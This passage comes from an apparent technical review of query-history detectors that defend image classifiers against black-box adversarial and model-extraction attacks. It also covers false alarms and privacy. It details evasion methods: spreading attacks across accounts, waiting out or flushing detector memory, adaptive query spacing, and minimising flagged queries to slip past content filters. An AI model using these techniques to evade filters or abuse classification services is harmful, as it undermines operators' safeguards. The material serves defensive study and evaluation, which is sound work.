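The results suggest that evaluations should also test simple attacks with unusual settings, since Square with 150 squares did more damage to QPA than either OARS or DazzlePatch. They also suggest measuring how often blind guesses fool the classifier, because repeated runs and larger budgets raise that rate even if the detector works perfectly.

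Ali and colleagues have published their code, so others can check these results. The three detectors' developers do not appear to have published a reply.

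## What bans, refusals and limited memory cost an attacker

When the detector finds a match, an attacker may lose a paid account, a single query or a day, depending on how the operator responds. Most responses also reveal something about the detector. Wang and colleagues list five options for AdvQDet: refuse the query, limit how many queries the user can send, return altered outputs, ban the account or IP address, or return the answer stored for the earlier query. They discuss the merits of these options but don't test them against each other.

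| Response to a match | What the attacker learns | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | that a recent query matched | the account |
| Refuse the query | that this query was too close to an earlier one | one query |
| Return a random label | that a match occurred, if the true label was already known | one query |
| Return the stored answer | that a match occurred, if the answer includes scores | one query, and some progress if the match goes unnoticed |

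### How much a ban reveals

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's estimate of 5.6 bits per banned account assumes that each query after the first 50 has a chance p of causing a ban. The number of queries it takes to cause one then reveals, on average, this many bits:

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{p}$$

For p = 1/18 this gives 5.6 bits per lost account, and no other value of p reveals more per query. An attacker with plenty of queries but few accounts can learn more from each account with a smaller p. With p = 1/1,000, each account lasts about 1,050 queries and reveals 11.4 bits.

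Delaying a ban tells the attacker less about which query triggered it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest waiting until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, so that a match at query 70 leads to a ban at query 128. If no account sends more than about a million queries (2²⁰), a ban can come at only 21 possible times, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, compared with up to 20 bits for an immediate ban. But the attacker can send up to twice as many queries before each ban, and so might need only half as many accounts.

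A finer schedule, which allows bans at query 50 and then at query counts 10% apart, raises the limit to 6.7 bits but gives the attacker at most 10% more queries. The auto-encoder attack, which triggered 97 detections, would still need about 88 accounts.

Delaying bans does little to stop an attacker who only wants to know how far apart to space queries. After each trial, the attacker can send unrelated pictures until the next time a ban could happen, then check whether the account has been banned. A ten-step binary search needs ten of these yes-or-no answers, so the attacker would lose at most ten accounts.

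### Refusals and false answers

Li and colleagues chose refusals for Blacklight because attackers can replace banned accounts and a mistaken ban heavily penalizes an ordinary user. They add that refusing queries stops an attack only if the detector catches most of the attack's queries. An attacker learns immediately from a refusal that a query was detected, and pays for only that one query. One OARS search uses 200 queries, which cost 30 cents at $1.50 per thousand.

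Li and colleagues also considered misleading the attacker with carefully biased answers. This would take more computation and record-keeping, and the operator would have to avoid accidentally giving correct answers. Wang and colleagues warn that altered outputs may still reveal something about the gradient.

Feng and colleagues think random labels or noisy scores could make it harder for OARS to adapt, but they point out that random labels can themselves give the attacker a misclassification. Suppose a CIFAR-10 service answers matched queries with one of its ten labels at random. If someone sends the same photograph of a dog twice, the second label will be wrong nine times out of ten. This is a serious problem if the label triggers an action, such as letting a forbidden picture through a filter, but it matters less if the attacker needs an image that will reliably fool the classifier later.

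Random labels are also easy to recognise. Feng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could study the distribution of the answers. An OARS search allows an even simpler check. The attacker sends slightly noisy copies of a photograph whose label is already known, so a different label usually means a match. With 20 copies in each trial, the attacker would almost certainly notice the pattern.

Returning the stored answer avoids both problems in most cases. If two NES probes match the same stored query, they get the same scores, so the measured slope is exactly zero, which reveals the match to the attacker. Identical labels usually don't reveal a match, because a noisy copy of a dog image would normally get the label "dog" anyway. An OARS search therefore could not easily distinguish a match from an ordinary answer.

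This response can repeat mistakes. If the first query was a successful transfer attack, anyone who later sends a close enough copy of that picture will get the same wrong answer until the operator clears the store.

### Many accounts, one store

If a detector stores each account's queries separately, an attacker can split one attack across many accounts. Against the 2019 encoder detector, each new account gives the attacker 50 queries without risk of detection.

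In the original tests, the detector flagged each attack hundreds or thousands of times, but Feng and colleagues later beat the same detector with between 2 accounts (for Square) and 21 (for HopSkipJump). Their attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time without OARS.

The attacks needed fewer accounts because they used far fewer queries. NES took 861 queries instead of 325,200, largely because it had access to scores. The Boundary Attack took 680 instead of 14,720, but it had an easier goal (any wrong label) and a different distance measure. If an account cost $10, the attacks would cost between $20 and $210, compared with nearly $64,000 for NES in the 2019 test.

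These counts include a test of whether accounts share a store of past queries. The attacker sends the same image from one account until the detector reacts, then sends it from a second account. If the detector reacts immediately, the accounts share a store. The test takes about 50 queries and one extra account. Square used 67 queries in total, so the attack itself took only about 17. An attacker who skipped the test could usually finish within the 50 queries that one account can send before the detector can react.

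A query store shared by all accounts removes the benefit of opening extra ones. Li and colleagues chose this design for QPA because they assume that switching accounts costs the attacker almost nothing.

An operator could also combine a shared store with bans. When QPA's developers ran the NES attack with OARS on ImageNet, Blacklight refused about 80 of 3,075 queries. Those refusals cost the attacker a few cents. If each had led to a ban, the attacker would have lost about 80 accounts, more than any of the attacks needed against the 2019 detector. The same policy would ban ordinary users whose pictures happened to match stored ones.

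### From $1,500 to a few dollars

Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated what it would cost to complete an attack from a single account without triggering a detection. They assumed that the attacker knows how many neighbours the detector averages, learns in advance which queries would match, and clears the detector's memory before each of them. The auto-encoder attack would require clearing the memory 97 times.

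If the operator keeps each query for 100 hours, the attacker must wait 100 hours 97 times, a total of 9,700 hours or about 404 days. If the operator keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures each time, or 970,000 in total. At the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google Cloud Vision charged, these would cost $1,455, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner round to $1,500. Without a detector, the attack's 13,400 queries would cost about $20.

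The time estimate depends on using a single account. With ten accounts taking turns, the 404 days would shrink to about 40.

Both estimates also assume a long attack. Without the test for a shared store, Feng and colleagues' SurFree attack needed about 96 queries, which fit into two batches of at most 50. The attacker would have to clear the memory only once, by waiting 100 hours or sending $15 worth of unrelated pictures. HopSkipJump would require clearing it 20 times, which would take 83 days or cost $300. Neither attacker would need to predict which queries would match, because clearing the memory after every 50 is enough. The attacks aren't fully comparable, though, since SurFree accepted any wrong label and the auto-encoder attack aimed for a particular one.

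OARS is cheaper still because it doesn't need to clear the memory. Feng and colleagues assume a price of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 640 more queries because of Blacklight, which would cost less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

These averages cover only successful attacks. HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight on half of the ImageNet images, and a failed attempt could use the full limit of 100,000 queries, which would cost $100 to $150. An attacker with one failure per success could therefore spend far more than the extra $18.

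### Waiting for the store to empty

The operator also has to clear a shared store eventually. In a pause-and-resume attack, the attacker stops after each refusal and continues once the store has been cleared. Blacklight's developers ran this strategy 100 times with each of five attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table assumes that the store is cleared once a day.

| Attack | Average queries | Average resets | Time needed |
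|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,125 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
| ECO | 5,133 | 5,132 | 14 years |
| NES, scores | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
| NES, labels only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

Except in the Boundary Attack, the attacker could send only about one query per day. But the wait applies to each image separately, so an attacker could work on a thousand unrelated images at the same time.

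Waiting for resets is much more practical when an attack needs fewer queries. The first query after a reset has no earlier attack queries to match, so even an attacker who gets only one answer a day needs no more days than queries. Wang and colleagues found that, on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, SurFree needed 77 queries on average and Square needed 17. At one query a day, those attacks would take about eleven weeks and two and a half weeks, respectively. An attacker using OARS doesn't need to wait, because Blacklight answers most of the attack's queries.

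QPA's developers estimate that a waiting attack would take 333 days. Their unmodified attacks used an average of 6,721 queries, and QPA needs an average of 20.2 queries to detect an attack. They divide the first number by the second and assume one reset a day.

The average of 6,721 queries covers 24 combinations of attack and dataset, which vary widely. One of them, NES on MNIST, takes 49,570 queries, almost a third of the total. By the same calculation, half of the combinations would take less than 110 days, and SurFree on CIFAR-10, with 167 queries, would take 9 days.

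The estimate also assumes that the attacker must continue one long attack across many resets. Ali and colleagues showed that this isn't always necessary, since the ordinary Square attack fooled the classifier behind QPA on about a third of images in a single run.

### The price of a longer memory

Disk space is cheap, so its price doesn't explain why operators would clear their query histories so often. The 2019 detector needs 512 bytes per query at 16-bit precision. Google Cloud Vision allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, so an account could send at most 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing them would take 5.5 GB and cost 14 cents a month at the cloud prices of the time.

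Shared stores are larger but still affordable. For 100 million queries, AdvQDet needs up to 191 GB, depending on the precision. Blacklight would need 160 GB, which would cost about $4 a month at the same cloud price. Fast memory for searching the store costs more than disk space, so QPA moves all but its highest-scoring groups to disk.

Another reason for resets, according to Blacklight, is that they let the operator choose new secret salts. The same picture then produces different hashes, so the old fingerprints are useless.

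If a service that receives 10 million queries a day cleared Blacklight's store monthly instead of daily, the store would grow from 16 GB to 480 GB. An attacker who waited for resets would need about 90 years instead of 3 with HopSkipJump, and one who sent a single Square query per reset would need about 17 months instead of 17 days. Clearing the store less often would do little against OARS, and a larger store gives ordinary pictures more chances to match by accident.

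### When the content itself is the risk

An attacker may be in more danger from the classifier than from its query history. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider services that filter out forbidden material, such as pornography or malware. In their work, a flagged query is one that the classifier labels as forbidden, whether or not it resembles an earlier query. Uploading harmless pictures costs almost nothing, but a few forbidden ones can get an account suspended. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

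$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the classifier flags, c₀ is the basic cost of each query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each flagged query.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original image's class as forbidden. The classifier flagged at least half of the queries from each attack, and 84% of those from the Boundary Attack. RayS, a hard-label attack for ℓ∞ budgets, needed only 328 queries, but the classifier flagged 244 of them.

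The remedy comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time from the bottom. Similarly, an attacker can start from an altered image that the filter allows and move towards the forbidden original in small steps until the filter flags a query.

Suppose the attacker wants to locate the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. A binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Moving in steps of that size takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Searching in large steps first, then in small steps within the interval found, takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. All three methods provide about 10 bits of information, so the yield per flagged query is about 2 bits for the binary search and 10 for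 the step-by-step search.

This works well for RayS, which uses most of its queries to measure distances to the boundary. The modified attack also stops a search early once it finds a large enough improvement. On three test tasks, it needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but two to three times as many queries in total.

HopSkipJump is harder to adapt because most of its queries only test which side of the boundary a point is on, and about half of those get flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these tests with distance measurements, which cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. They conclude that the change is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. At $1.50 per thousand queries, a flagged query would have to cost about $1.50, which is the expected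 loss from a 15% chance of losing a $10 account.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. The modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps, compared with 172 for the original. The changes were visible. They think the detector was harder to fool than the research models because real services accept only whole brightness steps, which makes small improvements impossible to measure.

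Avoiding flagged content can make an attack easier to detect from its query history. In the research tests, the modified RayS changed each pixel value by a thousandth of the brightness range at a time, or about a quarter of one brightness step. Blacklight would almost certainly match consecutive queries that close. A binary search sends far fewer near-copies but more forbidden images, so an operator who checks for both makes either method riskier. Moving by whole brightness steps might keep Blacklight from matching consecutive queries on ImageNet, but AdvQDet should still recognise them because its encoder was trained to ignore changes of up to 8 steps.

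## False alarms and their cost to ordinary users

Ordinary traffic also contains near-copies. Apps resend a picture when the connection drops, phones take bursts of photographs, and a security camera may send images of the same car park all night. Thousands of people may upload the same joke or news photograph in a day. Some services also receive many pictures of similar subjects, such as products on a white background, chest X-rays or close-ups of moles.

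No published test appears to use the query log of a working service. Researchers use photo collections instead, sometimes after removing exact copies. Blacklight's developers downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words and removed an average of 1,036 exact copies per word (1.3%), with 3,298 removed for "toaster". They also removed 33,227 of 587,137 video frames (5.7%). A real service would receive such copies, and Blacklight would match every one because identical pictures have identical fingerprints.

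Blacklight mostly matches digital copies. Random changes of 1.5 brightness steps per value alter about half of a small picture's hashes, so camera noise alone may keep two photographs of the same scene from matching. AdvQDet's encoder ignores changes this small, so AdvQDet can also match separate photographs of similar things.

### Why a larger store causes more chance matches

Suppose two unrelated pictures match with probability p. A new picture compared with n stored ones then matches at least one with probability

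$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

The approximation holds while np is small. If p is one in a billion, the chance is 0.1% with a million stored pictures and about 3% with 30 million. For a service that receives a million queries a day, the chance just before clearing the store would be 0.1% if it cleared daily and about 3% if it cleared monthly.

Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test collections, which hold at most 50,000 pictures each. The rate rose to 0.37% when its developers sent a million ImageNet pictures without clearing its store of past queries.

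The subject of the pictures also matters. The average rate for the Flickr photographs was also 0.37%, although there were only 80,000 pictures for each search word. Per stored picture, photographs of the same subject were therefore about 12 times as likely to match. The rate for individual search words ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail".

Keeping a separate store for each account avoids most of these matches. If 10,000 people each send the same popular picture once, a shared store matches every copy after the first, while separate stores produce no matches.

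### What a rate of 0.1% means in practice

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If each query carries the same independent risk, a user who sends 10,000 queries has a 99.995% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. The chance passes 50% at about 700 queries.

Real false alarms fall mostly on users whose own pictures resemble each other, such as the owner of a fixed camera. Because the calculation treats false alarms as independent, it overstates how many people a detector would affect and understates how often it would flag the worst-affected users.

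Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let a be the share of queries that belong to attacks, c the detection coverage and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{ac}{ac+(1-a)f}$$

Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and the detector flags 98% of attack queries and 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a million queries, it would flag 98 of the 100 attack queries and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

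The table shows the same calculation for QPA, using its average coverage of 96% and two of its measured false positive rates. For the last row, coverage is assumed to be the same on a service that receives video frames.

| Detector | False positive rate | Correct flags, 1 attack query in 100 | Correct flags, 1 attack query in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 98% coverage | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
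| QPA, standard photo collections | 0.04% | 96% | 19% |
| QPA, video frames | 0.23% | 81% | 4% |

Li and colleagues report that 98% of QPA's flags were correct, but they measured this with one attack query in every 100. The share of attack queries on a real service is unknown and would vary from hour to hour. One attack of several thousand queries would raise it sharply for a while. An attack's flags arrive close together, while false alarms from unrelated pictures are more spread out, so an operator could use timing to help tell them apart.

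### Refusals, bans and wrong answers

An ordinary user whose picture is refused loses one answer and can't get it by sending the picture again. The detector has stored the first attempt, so the second matches it exactly, and the service will keep refusing the picture until the operator clears the store. A user who resends a picture because the first answer was lost in transit is refused for the same reason.

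An operator could avoid false alarms from resent pictures by reusing the earlier answer for exact copies. An attacker learns nothing from sending the same picture twice, as long as the classifier always gives it the same answer. Reusing answers wouldn't help if an app compresses the picture again before resending it.

False alarms do more damage when they lead to bans. If every match led to a ban, an account would last about 1,000 queries on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 2019 detector, which bans accounts, reduces this risk by averaging 50 distances, so a few retries won't trigger it. A user whose camera sends a similar picture every minute could still lose their account within an hour.

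AdvQDet recommends answering a flagged query with the stored answer to the earlier query it resembles. This is the best response to a user who resends the same photograph, since the stored answer is still right. But it can be the worst response when the photograph merely resembles another person's, because the user gets an answer about the other picture, with no sign that anything went wrong. This does no harm if both pictures show sharks, but it could be dangerous if one shows a harmless mole and the other a cancer.

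### How researchers measured the published rates

The published rates run from 0% to over 30%, largely because researchers chose different pictures.

| Detector | False positive rate | Ordinary pictures used |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 encoder detector | 0.1% | CIFAR-10 training images |
| Blacklight, T = 25 | under 0.1% | four standard test collections |
| Blacklight, T = 15 | 0.74% | CIFAR-10 |
| Blacklight, T = 25 | 1.74% | video frames, exact copies removed |
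| Blacklight, T = 25 | 31.68% | video frames, in QPA's tests |
| PIHA | 23.66% | the same video frames |
| QPA | 0.23% | the same video frames |
| QPA | 0.04% | four standard collections, mixed with attacks |
| GWAD | 0% | CIFAR-10 |

The 2019 figure is the target that Chen, Carlini and Wagner used to set the threshold. They note that some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples, which examined inputs one at a time, accepted a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would produce 50,000 false flags a day.

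Both Blacklight figures for video come from YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. Blacklight's developers removed identical frames and measured 1.74%. QPA's developers repeatedly drew 100 videos at random, used every frame as a query and measured 31.68%. They don't mention removing identical frames.

Identical frames can explain only part of that gap. If Blacklight's developers had kept the 33,227 copies and the detector had flagged them all, its false-alarm rate would have been about 7.3%. The rest of the gap may come from how the two teams prepared the frames. A service that receives video would refuse one frame in 57 at one team's rate and almost one in three at the other's.

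QPA did much better on these frames because one close match isn't enough to trigger it. Li and colleagues explain that ordinary frames form many scattered clusters as the angle and lighting change, while attack queries form one dense cluster.

QPA's low false positive rate depends heavily on the neural network that makes its final decision. In a test with HopSkipJump attacks, removing the network raised the average rate from about zero to 5.29%, and the rate on CIFAR-10 to 9.26%. A new service would have to train its own network and measure the rate again.

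QPA's advantage on standard photographs is smaller than the published averages suggest. Its developers report average false-alarm rates of 0.04% for QPA, 0.17% for PIHA and 0.77% for Blacklight. Most of Blacklight's average comes from one test, the Boundary Attack on MNIST, where its rate was 13%. In the other 23 tests it averaged about 0.07%. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged about 0.05% of ordinary queries and QPA flagged about 0.11%.

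Ali and colleagues cite the 0% for GWAD from the original paper. CIFAR-10 is an easy test for this detector because its pictures are mostly unrelated. Footage of a still scene from a fixed camera would be much harder, because each frame would be the same picture plus fresh random noise. HopSkipJump's probes look similar, so GWAD could mistake the footage for that attack. Movement, changing light and video compression would weaken the resemblance, so only a test on camera footage could show how often GWAD would make this mistake.

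### AdvQDet and pictures that look alike

The AdvQDet paper reports no false positive rate, so Ali and colleagues measured it. They sent ordinary pictures of one kind at a time and counted a match whenever the similarity exceeded 0.90. The table shows some of the results.

| Pictures | Number tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Great white shark (ImageNet) | 50 | 58% |
| Grey whale (ImageNet) | 50 | 30% |
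| Killer whale (ImageNet) | 50 | 18% |
| Lemon (ImageNet) | 50 | 6% |
| Speed limit 60 (Chinese traffic signs) | 59 | 84.75% |
| No straight ahead (Chinese traffic signs) | 30 | 56.66% |
| No left turn (Chinese traffic signs) | 58 | 32.76% |
| Roundabout (Chinese traffic signs) | 16 | 0% |

Across all eight kinds of traffic sign, AdvQDet flagged about 105 of 260 pictures, or 40%. In a collection of skin photographs, it flagged 97.47% of those showing basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Ali and colleagues describe these as matches with photographs labelled non-cancerous. If AdvQDet responded to each match by returning the stored answer, almost every patient with this cancer could receive the answer for someone else's harmless lesion.

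The samples are small. With 50 pictures, the true rate for sharks could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. Ali and colleagues also say the ImageNet problem affects only certain classes, and they list seven, so these figures aren't an average for ImageNet.

The traffic-sign results may also overstate how often the detector raises false alarms. They used a threshold of 0.90, which makes matches easier than the 0.95 that AdvQDet's developers used for their own traffic signs. Ali and colleagues say that retraining the detector's extra tokens on such pictures might reduce the problem, but its developers presented AdvQDet as working on new kinds of picture without retraining.

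In another respect the tests were too easy, because a store of 50 pictures is tiny. Suppose the store started empty and every pair of shark pictures had the same chance of matching. A 4.2% chance per pair would be enough to flag 58% of the 50 pictures. With 50 sharks stored, the next picture would have an 88% chance of matching at least one of them. With 200 stored, the chance would exceed 99.9%, so a service for identifying sharks would soon flag almost every picture.

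These results may also help explain why no OARS attack got past AdvQDet in either published test. An encoder that treats many different sharks as the same picture makes it hard for an attacker to disguise one of them. It is unknown how much of this resistance would remain at a threshold that real users could tolerate.

### What a stricter threshold buys

An operator can make Blacklight stricter by lowering T, the number of shared hashes it tolerates. The published version of the Blacklight paper tests this against attackers with unusually large perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, lowering T from 25 to 15 raised detection of Boundary attacks from 75% to 100% and of HopSkipJump attacks from 55% to 80%. At a budget of 0.2, detection of HopSkipJump attacks stayed at 40%. The false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%, which would mean 7,400 more refusals per million ordinary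 queries.

The stricter setting does little against OARS. Feng and colleagues tested nearly the same change, raising the share of hashes that may differ in a match from 0.5 to 0.7. False positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. These success rates are presumably for CIFAR-10, because three of the attacks succeeded less often than that on ImageNet even at the usual threshold.

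The attacker loses so little because the probes only need to be slightly further apart. At T = 15, about 86% of the hashes have to differ instead of 70%, which raises the NES noise size σ needed on CIFAR-10 from about 0.009 to about 0.014. OARS can find this wider spacing automatically, so the operator gets little added protection for at least four times as many false alarms.

### The formal trade-off

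Hooda and colleagues tried to find how much any feature extractor can detect at a given false positive rate. They begin with a simple model in which the extractor rounds each of d pixel values to the nearest integer, and a query matches an earlier one only if all their rounded values agree. In this model, ordinary pictures cluster around widely separated points, and the attacker adds Gaussian noise of size β to one of them.

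The printed formula for this model contains a mistake. It uses the chance that every pixel value moves more than half a step, although one such move is enough to avoid a match. The printed limit is still true, but for a real image it is practically 100% and so says nothing. With the correct probability, the limit on the detection rate is

$$\alpha_{det} \le 1-\Big[1-\big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1\big)^d\Big](1-\alpha_{fp})$$

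where α_fp is the false positive rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image with α_fp = 0.1%, the limit is 82% when the noise is an eighth of a rounding step, 7% when it is 0.15 of a step, and 0.1% when it is a fifth. A little extra noise therefore defeats this detector almost completely. Changing the false positive rate makes much less difference, partly because the model has no threshold to adjust.

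The general result allows any extractor H that satisfies

$$K_L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert H(x_1)-H(x_2)\rVert \le K_U\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for every pair of images. K_L and K_U are the least and the most by which the extractor can stretch a distance. The detector declares a match when two feature vectors are within a threshold τ. The argument has three steps:

1. Two ordinary pictures closer than τ/K_U always match. If τ is large compared with the average distance M between ordinary pictures, many of them will be that close.
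2. A given false positive rate therefore limits the threshold. By Markov's inequality, which uses only the average distance, τ can be at most K_U M/(1 − α_fp).
3. An attack query x + δ can match x only if the noise δ is no longer than τ/K_L.

Together these give

$$\alpha_{det} \le P\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right)$$

The limit on the detection rate rises as more false positives are allowed and falls as attack queries get noisier, but it is very loose. Suppose ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are 18 apart on average and the extractor preserves distances exactly, so that K_U/K_L = 1. Noise with β = 0.01 has a typical length of 0.55, far below 18, so the theorem allows a detection rate of 100%. The limit drops below 100% only when β reaches about 0.32, almost a third of the brightness range. Raising the false positive rate α_fp from 0.1% to 1% increases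 the noise length at which this happens only from 18.02 to 18.18.

The theorem also defines a false positive as a match between two particular pictures, but a real detector compares each query with every stored picture. With a million stored pictures, keeping the false positive rate at 0.1% per query would require a rate of about one in a billion per pair.

If the theorem's ratio K_U/K_L is 1, the feature extractor only rescales pixel distance, and the detector can do no better than one that compares pixels. A better extractor has to stretch the distances between unrelated pictures more than those between near-copies, which requires a ratio above 1. A large ratio doesn't guarantee this, because an extractor that did the opposite would also have one. Blacklight's hashes don't fit the theorem's assumptions, because two different images can have the same fingerprint, which makes K_L zero.

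The experiments support the trade-off better than the theorem does. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures from ImageNet and from TinyImages, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and measured detection on noisy copies of 100 pictures. At every noise size, thresholds that caught more noisy copies also flagged more ordinary pictures. Both detectors did poorly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01.

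They also tried to test the role of the ratio by measuring how much each extractor stretched the distance between a picture and its noisy copy. The stretch varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, and PIHA also detected more at the same false positive rate. This agrees with the theorem, but the test compared only two extractors and included no pairs of unrelated pictures, which the ratio also depends on.

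### The privacy of stored queries

Stateful detection requires the operator to keep a record of users' queries, including those from the great majority who are not attackers. Storing encodings or hashes instead of the pictures reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

Anyone who has the store and the feature extractor can check whether a particular picture is in the store by processing a copy and looking for a match. This is easier with AdvQDet because its encoder is based on CLIP, which is public, although the added tokens need not be public. QPA also records which queries resemble each other and keeps those links on disk until its daily reset.

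Blacklight's fingerprints reveal little without the secret salts. A thief who also took the salts could recover part of a small picture. A window of 20 values with six possible levels each has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 million billion, combinations. Trying them all at a billion hashes a second would take six weeks. The 50 windows in a fingerprint could then reveal up to a third of a CIFAR-10 picture, at six brightness levels. The longer windows used for ImageNet have far too many combinations to search this way.

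A shared store can also leak information to other users even if nobody steals it. Someone with a copy of a leaked document or a private photograph can send it to the service to test whether it has been submitted before. If the service refuses it, someone has probably sent a near-copy since the last reset. A lower false positive rate makes this test more reliable. Keeping a separate store for each account prevents this leak but lets an attacker evade detection by switching accounts.

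The same weakness allows deliberate interference. An online shop's product photographs are public, so a rival could send them to a classification service before the shop does. If the service kept a query history shared across users and refused any query that matched it, the service would then refuse the shop's own queries until the next reset.

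## Query-history detection outside image classification

Detectors for image classifiers rely on the fact that a picture can change slightly in every pixel and still look the same. A program or a sentence can't change that slightly, so a detector for these inputs needs another way to measure similarity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested building a separate similarity encoder for each new kind of input. Even with images, some attacks don't need near-copies; for example, an attacker who wants to copy a whole model has no reason to keep returning to one image.

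### Detecting attempts to copy a model

In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of a model on the original's answers, either to avoid paying for the service or to use the copy as a surrogate. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, describes a detector that uses query history to detect such attacks. It predates the 2019 encoder detector.

Many copying attacks at the time began with a few natural pictures and then sent synthetic ones, made by shifting earlier pictures by a fixed step. The distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Juuti and colleagues expected much the same of the distances between an ordinary user's pictures. A fixed step produces a spike in the curve instead. PRADA looks for that spike in each user's queries:

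1. It measures the ℓ2 distance from each new query to the nearest stored query with the same label, and adds the distance to a list.
2. It stores the query only if it is far enough from the others, which saves memory.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it drops any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest.

The test computes

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

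where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. W is close to 1 for a bell curve. PRADA declares an attack if W falls below a threshold δ. A single close pair has little effect on W, while distances that are all large can still fail the test if they bunch together.

On MNIST, PRADA detected two copying attacks within 40 queries of the attacks switching from natural to synthetic pictures, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, it missed one attack at a threshold of δ = 0.87 because the attack used such large steps that the distances between its queries resembled those between natural pictures. Raising δ to 0.94 caught the attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms on sequences of 30 photographs taken as a car approaches a sign.

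An attacker can also send dummy queries, which don't help train the copy but bring the distances between queries closer to a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. One MNIST attack with 1,600 queries would need 14,274 dummy queries, costing about $21 at $1.50 per thousand. The estimate is a lower bound, because they picked suitable distances without creating pictures to match. When they tried to create such pictures by adding noise, they soon had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked. Chen, Carlini and Wagner list dummy queries and query blinding as weaknesses of PRADA, since it compares raw pixels.

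Later copying attacks don't need dummy queries. *ES Attack* (2020) describes one that generates its pictures from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 pictures the attack produced for MNIST. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA may also miss an attacker who sends only natural pictures like those the model was trained on, because such queries can look the same as ordinary use.

Near-identical queries are still useful evidence of an attack when the attacker builds each query from an earlier one. Hooda and colleagues say this is why SEAT, a 2021 detector, succeeded. SEAT could force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

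### Detecting the reuse of a model for another task

Adversarial reprogramming makes someone else's classifier do a different job. Suppose an attacker wants to sort photographs of skin lesions but has access only to an ImageNet classifier. The attacker puts every photograph inside the same frame of coloured pixels and uses six ImageNet labels, including "goldfish" and "tiger shark", to stand for one type of lesion. The attacker then estimates gradients, much as NES does, and adjusts the frame until the classifier gives the right labels.

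*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applied the 2019 method to this attack, with a new encoder but the same average over 50 neighbours. The experiments used lesion photographs and eye scans with two ImageNet classifiers. They also included attackers who built the frame on a surrogate and then refined it on the target.

| Attack | Queries | Detections | Share of possible detections | Accuracy on the new task |
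|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the target | 43,680–134,400 | 779–2,266 | 83–97% | 77–80% |
| Built on a surrogate, then refined | 4,680–26,400 | 73–461 | 68–89% | 76–82% |

The fourth column gives detections as a percentage of the maximum possible, which is one per 51 queries, so even 97% means that under 2% of the queries led to a detection. Using a surrogate reduced the number of lost accounts by about four-fifths or more without making the finished frame less accurate.

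An attacker may need more queries than the totals given. Those totals match a single pass over the test pictures, but Zheng and colleagues describe ten passes over a larger training set.

It is also unclear what the detector recognised. The attacks with the fewest queries used only six for each medical picture, so most of the 50 neighbours must have contained other pictures. The detector may have responded to the frame that the queries shared, or just to the resemblance between medical images. If it responded to the resemblance, it might also flag an ordinary user who sends a lot of medical images. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold using ImageNet pictures and didn't test the detector against an attacker who tried to evade it.

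### Malware treated as a picture

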